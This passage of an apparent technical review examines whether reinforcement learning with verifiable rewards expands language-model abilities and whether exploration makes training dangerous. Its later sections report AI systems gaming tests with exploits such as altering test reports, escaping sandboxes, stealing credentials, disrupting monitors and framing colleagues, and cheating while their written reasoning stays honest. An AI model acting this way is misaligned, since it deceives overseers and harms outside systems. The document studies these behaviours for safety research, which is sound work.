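Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They held out 821 problems for testing:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
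| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, pass@1 had made most of its gain, while coverage had barely changed and was slightly higher on MATH-500. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. The narrowing in this run looks more like a result of long training on the same 2,000 problems than an immediate effect of RLVR.

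The claim that the starting model could already produce every solution the trained model found rests partly on perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Low perplexity means that a model assigns the text high probability per token. Under the starting model, the trained model's responses had perplexity as low as the starting model's own more typical responses. This test covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide an unlikely step. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only about 1.4%.

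Distillation, by contrast, increased coverage. After Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, its pass@k was well above the original model's at every k that Yue and colleagues tested, as one would expect if the student learns what its teacher found by exploring.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

If many of the starting model's correct answers at large k are lucky guesses, pass@k overstates how many problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 rarely solved problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without any working. The starting model then had valid solutions to 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model to 4 of 6.

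These counts are small, and it is hard to judge whether a solution's reasoning is valid. Yue and colleagues print one solution as an example of correct reasoning, but it contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 where its own terms add up to 905. The errors cancel, so its answer of 73 is correct.

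Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied with a measure that counts an attempt as a success only if a judge also accepts its reasoning. On that measure, RLVR kept its advantage at large k. Another reply was that the training had been too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for much longer on tasks from several domains and reported lasting gains in pass@k, especially on tasks where the starting model did poorly.

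### Separating the prompt from the training

The prompt format may explain much of the disagreement. *Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026) studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length before answering. A common prompt format suppresses this reasoning by inserting an empty block where it would go. Training under this format may partly teach the model to reason at length again.

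To measure that part, Lin and colleagues used the model's unlabelled responses to find the direction in its weights to which its output was most sensitive, then moved the weights one step in that direction. They took the step's length from a model trained with GRPO, but used no reference answers or rewards to find the direction. Responses became about four times as long, and accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose by 13.8 points. Forty steps of GRPO raised it by 26.4 points, so roughly half of that gain was available without learning from any reward.

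They then measured coverage after 100 steps of GRPO. The first two score columns below use 250 of the harder MATH problems. The last uses 50 problems that the starting model had failed 64 times with its reasoning suppressed, and it counts only solutions that a language-model judge accepted, over 192 fresh attempts:

| Prompt format | Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Hard problems with a valid solution |
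|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning suppressed | None | 25.8% | 89.6% | 16% |
| Reasoning suppressed | GRPO, reasoning suppressed | 62.9% | 92.8% | 52% |
| Reasoning allowed | None | 61.4% | 92.8% | 50% |
| Reasoning allowed | GRPO, reasoning suppressed | 68.6% | 93.2% | 60% |
| Reasoning allowed | GRPO, reasoning allowed | 63.9% | 92.4% | 52% |

When the format is the same before and after training, pass@256 hardly changes, and the rise from 50% to 60% on hard problems is only five problems, so it could be chance. Training appears to more than triple the number of hard problems for which the model has a valid solution when the starting model's reasoning is suppressed. The untrained model does almost as well as the trained one once the prompt lets it reason, although it also had twice the token limit in that condition. The table also supports Wen and colleagues' concern about lucky answers.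 With reasoning suppressed, the starting model reached the right answer on 48% of the hard problems but had a valid solution for only 16%.

Some of the improvement went beyond format. Lin and colleagues took 193 partial solutions, altered one digit in the last step of each and asked the model to continue. The starting model reached the correct answer 8.8% of the time. Shifting the weights raised this to 17.9% at best, whereas 100 steps of GRPO raised it to between 43% and 53% in three runs. GRPO made the model much better at recovering from an error, even though the set of problems it could solve at all stayed about the same. The study used one small model and only 100 steps, so it cannot test the claim that much longer training extends that set.

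### Evidence from a larger model and from search

In July 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues reported larger-scale evidence in *Ring-Zero*. They applied RLVR to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, without first training it on demonstrations. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that the model first discovers solutions and later learns to produce them reliably, so both sides of the dispute describe part of the same run.

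The early rise is hard to explain if training can never go beyond the starting model, at least within any practical number of attempts. But it does not show that the model invented new methods. The starting model rarely wrote step-by-step derivations, and the reward included a point for following the required format, so part of the rise may be the kind of release that Lin and colleagues measured. Tang, Cao and colleagues themselves describe the early gains as unlocking dormant abilities, and they argue that reinforcement learning cannot supply mathematical concepts missing from pretraining.

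Their recipe also let the model move further from its starting point than a KL penalty against a fixed reference model would. During the first stage, they replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how far the model moved within each interval instead of over the whole run. Scale also seemed to matter. The trillion-parameter model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 in this stage, while a 104-billion-parameter model reached 71.2%. The smaller model reached 86.2% when it imitated responses from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

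Tasks with tools might leave more to discover, because what the model can do next depends on what it has already found. To look up the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first find out who the director is. If the agent may search only once per attempt, more attempts can't replace the second search. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts, each with at most T rounds of search.

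They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 200 questions, once with GRPO and once by imitating expert search records for the same questions. On 100 test questions that required chained searches, with 64 attempts and five rounds, the starting model solved 77, the GRPO model 81 and the imitation model 73. At one attempt, the starting model was slightly ahead of the GRPO model (36.3% against 33.5%), so more attempts favoured the GRPO model, the reverse of the pattern in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

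The sample is too small to show that reinforcement learning extended the agent's abilities. The GRPO model solved five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Some differences are also normal with 64 attempts per question, since a model that solves a question on 1% of attempts will fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems not used in training, each model solved three that the other missed.

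The contrast with imitation is stronger. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, while the imitation model solved only one that the GRPO model missed. Imitation also reduced the median number of different query sequences in 64 attempts from 44 to 10, while GRPO raised it to 51. But Zhai and colleagues built the expert records from the dataset's annotations, so the wording may have been unlike the model's own. More naturally worded or more varied demonstrations might have preserved more of the variety in queries.

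### Escaping a reward that is always zero

The clearest cases of training going beyond the starting model come from tasks designed so that the starting model almost never succeeds. Ordinary RLVR cannot start learning on these tasks because all the answers in each group are wrong, and the lower bound on sampling limits how much an exploration bonus could help. A developer therefore has to change the reward, the tasks or the data.

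Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, changed the reward. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes programming puzzles adapted from a 2010 video game, in a programming language they invented for the purpose. The programs must sort robots by the sequence of colours each one carries. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. These 12,800 failures suggest an average success rate below about one in 4,000. GRPO with a reward for passing every test made no progress.

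They next gave partial credit, equal to the share of tests a program passed, which gets learning started even when no program is correct. Suppose 4 of 16 programs pass six tests out of ten and the other 12 pass five. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the advantages are the same as if the first four had passed every test and the other 12 had passed none.

With partial credit, the model's score stopped rising after about 100 steps, while fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. A likely reason is that some bad programs score well. For instance, a program that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is correct. Sun, Cao and colleagues therefore used partial credit only as a warm-up, then went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 more steps, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate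 rose abruptly, and by the end it solved nearly all of them.

This is strong evidence against a practical ceiling at the starting model, because solutions that had negligible probability before training became routine after it, as in the film-quote experiment with partial credit. But on a harder family of puzzles from the same game, partial credit rose a little and complete success stayed at zero. Training on easier puzzles first could replace the warm-up, but only if they resembled the target. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, which also required finding patterns, while puzzles of similar difficulty about reading colours as binary numbers did not.

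#### Tasks at the edge of competence

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained their own 100-million-parameter models from scratch, because nobody knows exactly what data commercial models were pretrained on. They pretrained the models on synthetic arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to problems from different ranges of difficulty. They counted a response as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky answers.

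On problems within the pretraining range, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided that the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. The starting model could still solve some of these in 128 attempts. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved, did not bring the same gains.

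Training on moderately hard problems can help a model solve harder ones. Suppose a model gets each operation right 80% of the time, independently. It solves 6.9% of 12-step problems and 1.2% of 20-step problems. If training on 12-step problems raises its accuracy per operation to 95%, it solves 36% of 20-step problems without having trained on any. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and updating the selection as the model improves.

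The same approach cannot make up for material that is missing or too rare in pretraining. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often pretraining included simple problems set in a second context, such as a school instead of a zoo. With none, or with 0.1% of the data, GRPO did not carry the model's skills over to the new context, even though half of the GRPO problems came from it. With 1%, the skills carried over, even to problems with 20 operations.

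#### Hints from offline solutions

Offline data can provide the first successes. A model is much more likely to earn a reward if it receives the beginning of a known solution and only has to finish it. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model finds each with probability 0.1. It then completes the proof about once in ten billion attempts, but if it is given the first eight steps, it succeeds about once in 100. A developer can shorten the given portion as the model improves, until the model has to find the whole proof.

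*Primitives and Paths* proposes using a similar procedure as a diagnostic, by measuring how the success rate changes with the number of steps supplied. A sharp rise suggests that the model can carry out the steps but not combine them. The paper also describes methods that add complete written solutions during reinforcement learning for questions the model can't yet solve. These methods combine imitation with online training, so a gain from them does not show that exploration found the new solution.

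### Whether training can teach a model to combine skills

Combining known skills is a natural test of whether a model has learned something new, because a model may master each skill without ever having used them together. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models individual functions but withheld all combinations. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and this ability carried over to new settings.

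In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a different result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic modulo 11 with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. When the demonstrations included two-part problems, where the answer to one part fed into the next, GRPO extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. When they included only single problems, GRPO did not improve performance on chains, even though the model had each separate skill.

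Another of their experiments shows how much a model can gain by choosing better among methods it already knows. The model could work forward from the starting number or backward from the result, and each method suits one type of problem. Models that had seen demonstrations of both methods, chosen at random, scored 47.0% on problems longer than those demonstrated. GRPO raised this to 95.7%, mainly by teaching the models when to use each method. It raised the score of models that had seen only the forward method from 57.0% to 58.3%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw a model develop a new method.

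The experiments in *Primitives and Paths* help to explain the conflict. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, with 9 followed by 0. Three small models learned both almost perfectly, some of them with 100 additional examples that combined the operations. All then received the same 150 updates of GRPO on combined problems:

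| Model | Combined examples before GRPO | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |

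Without combined examples, all three models looked the same before GRPO, but only Gemma learned. It could learn because, before GRPO, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which gave GRPO a few successes to build on. If it solved each of the six only once, that is about one success in 20,000 attempts. The two Qwen models apparently had no such successes.

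Reinforcement learning can therefore appear to create a combination that the starting model already produced very occasionally. This may have happened in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, and the lack of such rare successes may explain Krishnamurthy and colleagues' failure, but testing this would require success rates on the training problems from before training began. If this explanation is right, the two papers disagree about how rare a first success can be, which depends on the model and the number of samples as much as on the algorithm. The table also shows that just 100 offline examples were enough to move both Qwen models from no progress to substantial gains, and pass@64 rose along with pass@1.

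### Variants of GRPO that aim to explore more

Developers would prefer a change to the algorithm that preserves coverage without new rewards or data. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms from the same starting model, all without a KL penalty. DAPO needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the others, because it replaces unanimous groups:

| Algorithm | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
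|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 96.4% |

None of these algorithms widened coverage much, and DAPO's extra sampling did not preserve it on the Omni-MATH test. Most of the differences at 256 attempts amount to only a few problems. Three of the algorithms slightly outperformed the starting model on the Omni-MATH test and all six did on MATH-500, so Yue and colleagues' results are less negative than their summary suggests.

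Other adjustments had modest or unwelcome effects:

| Change to GRPO | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|
| 32 answers per group instead of 8 | Slightly higher pass@k, but still below the starting model at large k |
| Small KL penalty | Similar pass@1, much lower pass@128 |
| Higher temperature when testing the trained model | Slightly higher pass@k, but still below the starting model |
| Bonus for retrieving unfamiliar documents | Four search questions gained and three lost, compared with five and one for plain GRPO |

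The first three rows come from Yue and colleagues and the last from Zhai and colleagues. The result for the KL penalty is surprising, since staying close to the starting model should help preserve what it can do. The temperature test matched the randomness of the trained model's output to the starting model's, so a loss of variety in wording does not fully explain the loss of coverage. The search bonus rewarded new documents whether or not they were useful, and so few questions changed outcome that its effect could be due to chance.

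Sun, Cao and colleagues also tried reusing rare successes in the DELTA puzzles. They stored correct programs and added up to three to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The breakthrough came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final success rate, probably because the stored programs no longer resembled what it would write. This replay needs a first success to store, so it can shorten the long wait after the warm-up but could not have replaced the partial credit that made those successes possible.

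## The case that exploration makes training dangerous

In the DELTA puzzles, online training made a model solve almost every problem in a family where it had previously failed 12,800 times in a row. If the reward had paid for cheating, the same process might have made cheating routine. This possibility underlies the view that a developer can make a model safer by not letting it explore. The argument has four premises:

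1. Some harmful behaviours are absent from curated data.
2. Exploration against an imperfect reward finds these behaviours and reinforces them.
3. Training on fixed data does neither.
4. The benefits that a developer loses by not exploring are worth giving up.

The claims about exploration involve two separate dangers. Trying an action can do damage even if the learner never repeats it. A learner can also try something harmless in a test environment, earn a reward for it, and make a habit of it.

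### Harm done by trying

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Tutorial, Review, and Perspectives on Open Problems*, define offline reinforcement learning as using previously collected data without gathering more during training. They name healthcare, education and robotics as areas where it could automate decisions. In healthcare, learning from old medical records avoids the injuries a learner could cause by trying out drug doses on patients.

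Researchers working on safe exploration try to limit this damage without giving up online learning. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) reviews the main methods, many of them taken from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. A developer can penalize risk in the objective, have the agent copy an expert or ask for help, let it explore in simulation, or restrict it to actions it can probably undo.

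Cohen, Catt and Hutter study agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, meaning that their expected future reward approaches the best still available to them. They prove that an agent with the strong form of this guarantee must try every computable course of action infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tried something nine times and then stopped for good. Another possible environment would look identical up to that point but give maximum reward forever after the tenth attempt. The agent would never find this out, so it would not be optimal in that environment.

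If each attempt at one of those courses of action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. It will therefore eventually destroy itself unless it loses access to everything that could destroy it, an outcome Cohen, Catt and Hutter call incapacitation. The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever.

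The danger comes from the guarantee, because an agent that only maximizes expected reward can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and there is a 50% chance that it will never give any reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start is worth 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop trying it.

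Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. The agent asks the mentor to act more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less. The approach resembles distillation, where a teacher has already done the exploring. The agent is only as safe as its mentor, but the mentor does not have to recognize every danger. For example, a pilot may never fly a particular lethal manoeuvre just because it is complicated and unfamiliar.

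No standard method for training language models is guaranteed to be optimal in every environment. PPO and GRPO explore through ordinary sampling, which often becomes less varied during training. The theorem also concerns a single run without restarts, whereas a model that writes a wrong proof gets a new prompt afterwards. If a response's only effect is a score, a bad response does no lasting damage outside the model's weights.

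Agents that run code are a harder case, because the sandbox around them may have gaps. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for answers to a cybersecurity test escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) describes a smaller incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model kept trying until its code contacted internet services outside the institute, though it did no damage. Anthropic also discovered that some of its runs had internet access, and found an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

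The OpenAI and AISI incidents happened during tests, which developers would run on an offline-trained model too. But online training involves many more attempts, and a gap in its sandbox would expose outside systems in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built better monitoring, and kept some of them paused for manual review. Harm caused during exploration is therefore a real concern for agents with tools, but it gives little reason to avoid exploration when training a model to answer mathematics problems.

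### Habits learned from what is tried

Reward hacking is much older than language models. Anthropic gives the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for reaching checkpoints along the course. The program never finished the race because it scored more by circling the same checkpoints forever.

GRPO can reinforce an exploit very quickly once it appears. On a problem too hard for the model to solve honestly, an exploit may be the only success in a group of 16 answers, and GRPO weights a lone success heavily. An exploit that the model uses in 1% of its answers will appear in about 15% of groups, but one that it uses in one answer in a million will appear in only about one group in 60,000. The premise that exploration "finds and reinforces" harmful behaviour therefore depends on two claims, and it is harder to establish that exploration finds the behaviour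 than that it reinforces it.

#### Where the exploits came from

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI rebuilt the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and left three ways to pass without a solution. A program could return an object that counts as equal to any answer, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or alter the test report.

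As in the original experiment, the developers described these exploits to the models before the models could discover them through reinforcement learning. In one version, the prompt explained the exploits and told the model not to use them. In the other, the developers first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic articles, research papers and blog posts that described the exploits, and the prompt did not mention them.

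All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the exploits were in the prompt. With the documents alone, the two Olmo 3 models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not, and Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration to get any cheating. They did this by enlarging the groups of answers and raising the cap on how much one update can increase a token's probability.

Both the data and exploration therefore contributed to the cheating. Without a description of the exploits, the original models never cheated before reinforcement learning, and the models trained on the documents did so very rarely. Training on the documents made the models sample the exploits occasionally, and the reward then made them common. None of the three main settings trained a model on the exploitable problems without describing the exploits somewhere, so the experiment can't show whether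 reinforcement learning would have found them by itself.

Leaving examples of cheating out of a preference dataset can't remove what a model learned about cheating from earlier text. When Golechha and colleagues asked the original models general questions about reward hacking, up to 7% of answers mentioned one of the three exploits, so ordinary training text had already taught the models something about these tricks. However, the models showed no noticeable tendency to use them on a coding problem.

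*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) placed models in four games with flaws in their rules or scoring, such as a chance to tamper with the reward or to grade their own work. The models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to. This is better evidence that models can discover some loopholes on their own, though the starting model might already try simple ones occasionally. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration Hacking* that a sufficiently capable model may also influence what it explores, and therefore what training reinforces.

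#### How far the habit spreads

Golechha and colleagues then tested whether models that had learned to cheat would also misbehave elsewhere. These runs had no KL penalty, and the figures are the percentage of responses that a strict language-model judge considered misaligned:

| Model | Source of the exploits | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
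|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

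The effect is large on one or two tests and small on the rest. As a control, Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the exploits disabled. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its control. The difference was less clear for the first Olmo 7B run, despite its 65%, because its control had also become more misaligned. The synthetic documents raised the overall misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their model. Some of the bad behaviour therefore came from training on documents about cheating. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* also found misaligned answers after purely supervised training on examples of reward hacking.

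One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, in the hope that learning to cheat won't lead it to behave badly in other ways. In the AISI experiments, Olmo 7B learned to cheat under all six prompts tested, and the inoculation prompts produced the most misbehaviour on the monitor and colleague tests. Golechha and colleagues describe these results as less clear than those of MacDiarmid and colleagues.

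In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues reported evidence from a much stronger model in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained an Opus-class Anthropic model on 80 real training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint they started from never made an unauthorized attack in the simulations.

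The model did not become malicious in general. It appeared aligned when no grader was apparent and misbehaviour offered no reward, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for this kind of pattern, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. The comparison with the earlier checkpoint is good evidence that training on exploitable tasks can cause serious harm. But the team chose those tasks because they were exploitable, and the comparison can't separate the effect of exploring from the effect of rewarding the wrong thing.

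#### Cheating by released models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often current AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each agent's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA gives the tracker's figures for Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%), Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

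These rates don't isolate the effect of exploration, because the models also differ in their pretraining text, training tasks, reward checks and later safety training. All of them probably went through online reinforcement learning, and if so, exploration alone can't explain why the rates range from under 1% to over 60%. Two models from the same developer differ by nearly 55 percentage points. AISI's cybersecurity tests found attempted cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs by five OpenAI and Anthropic models, and AISI attributes much of such behaviour to the specific training techniques used, including alignment training.

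### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty that is meant to keep the benefits of exploration while ruling out extreme behaviour can permit more than a developer might expect. If the starting model gives a harmful response once in a million samples and training keeps the KL divergence at 10 or less, the trained model could still give that response about 76% of the time. A limit of 10 is also fairly strict, since all the summarization models that Song and colleagues trained had more than twice that divergence.

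#### When reward errors have heavy tails

Whether training moves towards a harmful response depends on the errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and show that the outcome depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

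Suppose a reward error above t has probability 1/t³ under the starting model. Training could raise the probability of errors above 10,000 from 10^(−12) to 0.001. The average reward would rise by at least about 10, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.02, because the model behaves as before 99.9% of the time. With a threshold of a million and a new probability of 0.00001, the gain is the same and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003. A KL penalty of any fixed strength can therefore allow a policy with an enormous reward and no real improvement in quality. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 however high the threshold.

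The χ² penalty from Huang and colleagues would be large in this example, because the average density ratio is about a million at the lower threshold and 100 million at the higher one. With an even heavier tail, such as 1/t^1.5, this penalty would also shrink towards zero.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for token sequences to which one of the models gave very high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse cases. They note that their theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and that training may not reach them.

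A verifier that gives a reward of 0 or 1 avoids this failure, because a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail. The reward can still be hacked, since an exploit gets the same 1 as a genuine solution.

Light tails guarantee good results only if errors are also independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think they are not in practice, and give an example where this can cause failure. True quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for very good and very bad responses, but for those within 1 of the average it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go mostly to unexceptional responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that selecting for ever higher reward brings true quality back to the average. With these numbers it would level off at 1 instead, because the better of these responses need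 smaller errors to score highly. Either way, true quality stops improving while the reward keeps rising.

#### When the starting model only imitates people

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) identify a problem that remains even when the KL divergence is small. Developers trust the people who wrote the training text, but the KL penalty compares the trained model with an imitation of those people. Suppose people never do something, but the imitation does it one time in a thousand. A trained model that also does it that often can have zero KL divergence from the imitation but infinite KL divergence from the people.

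The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of what people do and gives shorter programs more weight. One program behaves like people in all situations, while another does so only until some event occurs for the first time, and then maximizes reward. Both fit the existing data equally well, so the imitator can't rule out the second. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the second program keeps at least about a millionth of the first program's weight. A reinforcement learner can then adopt the reward-maximizing behaviour after the event with a total KL divergence of at most about 14, no matter how long it acts.

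More training data helps very little, because new situations keep arising and some of them can always be described simply. The argument assumes that maximizing the reward would be harmful and that the learner can learn how to maximize it. It also concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which no real network is, so Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested whether a language model would show a similar weakness.

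In one experiment, Mixtral, an open language model, wrote a conversation between a teacher and a student. A reinforcement learner controlled the teacher's words and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Starting the silence used most of the budget, and continuing it used almost none. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained teacher better 89% of the time, and 85% of the time when the budget was 10.

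A KL budget of 10 allows a policy to settle on behaviour that the starting model shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. When they made the conversations longer without changing the total budget, silence was at least as frequent, even though the KL divergence per token fell. Behaviour can therefore change completely while the average KL divergence per token stays small. The experiment supports the claim that a policy kept close to an imitator can still adopt simple, unhuman behaviour, but silence is a mild failure, and the experiment does not test the theorem's more alarming predictions.

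Their proposed solution is to make the imitator pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns, and the leftover probability is the chance that it asks for help. If any plausible model assigns an action zero probability, the learner can't take it. They prove that, with high probability, a learner that stays close to this imitator also stays close to the person. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic model, and the learner sometimes has to wait for a human.

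#### What the penalty did in practice

Golechha and colleagues' experiments with the exploits in the prompt also show that a modest KL penalty may do little to prevent reward hacking. They set β to 0, 0.005 or 0.02, and the models learned to cheat at most of these values, though faster when β was lower. In the runs with β = 0.02 that they examined closely, the model often kept trying to solve the problem honestly in its written reasoning and then cheated anyway, which would make cheating harder to detect from the reasoning. The penalty may favour this pattern because it is smaller when the model changes only the few tokens that carry out the exploit than when it also changes hundreds of tokens of reasoning, but the comparison rests on very few runs.

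By a rough calculation, the KL penalty was too small to stop the cheating. Making a one-in-a-million response certain requires a KL divergence of 13.8, which at β = 0.02 gives a penalty of 0.28 points, while passing the tests earned 4 points. The comparison is approximate because GRPO-style training rescales rewards. β would have to be about 0.29 to cancel the incentive to cheat. But a penalty that strong would also cancel the incentive to learn an honest solution that started out just as rare, because the penalty depends only on how unlikely a response was, not on whether it is good.

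## Whether training without exploration keeps behaviour within the data

Offline training can't discover an exploit by trial and error, because it doesn't sample new responses from the model. But a preference loss can still move probability to responses that nobody compared, and some of those are harmful. The case against exploration assumes that training on fixed data neither finds harmful behaviour nor reinforces it, and the second part of that assumption can fail.

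### Refusal training that made models refuse less

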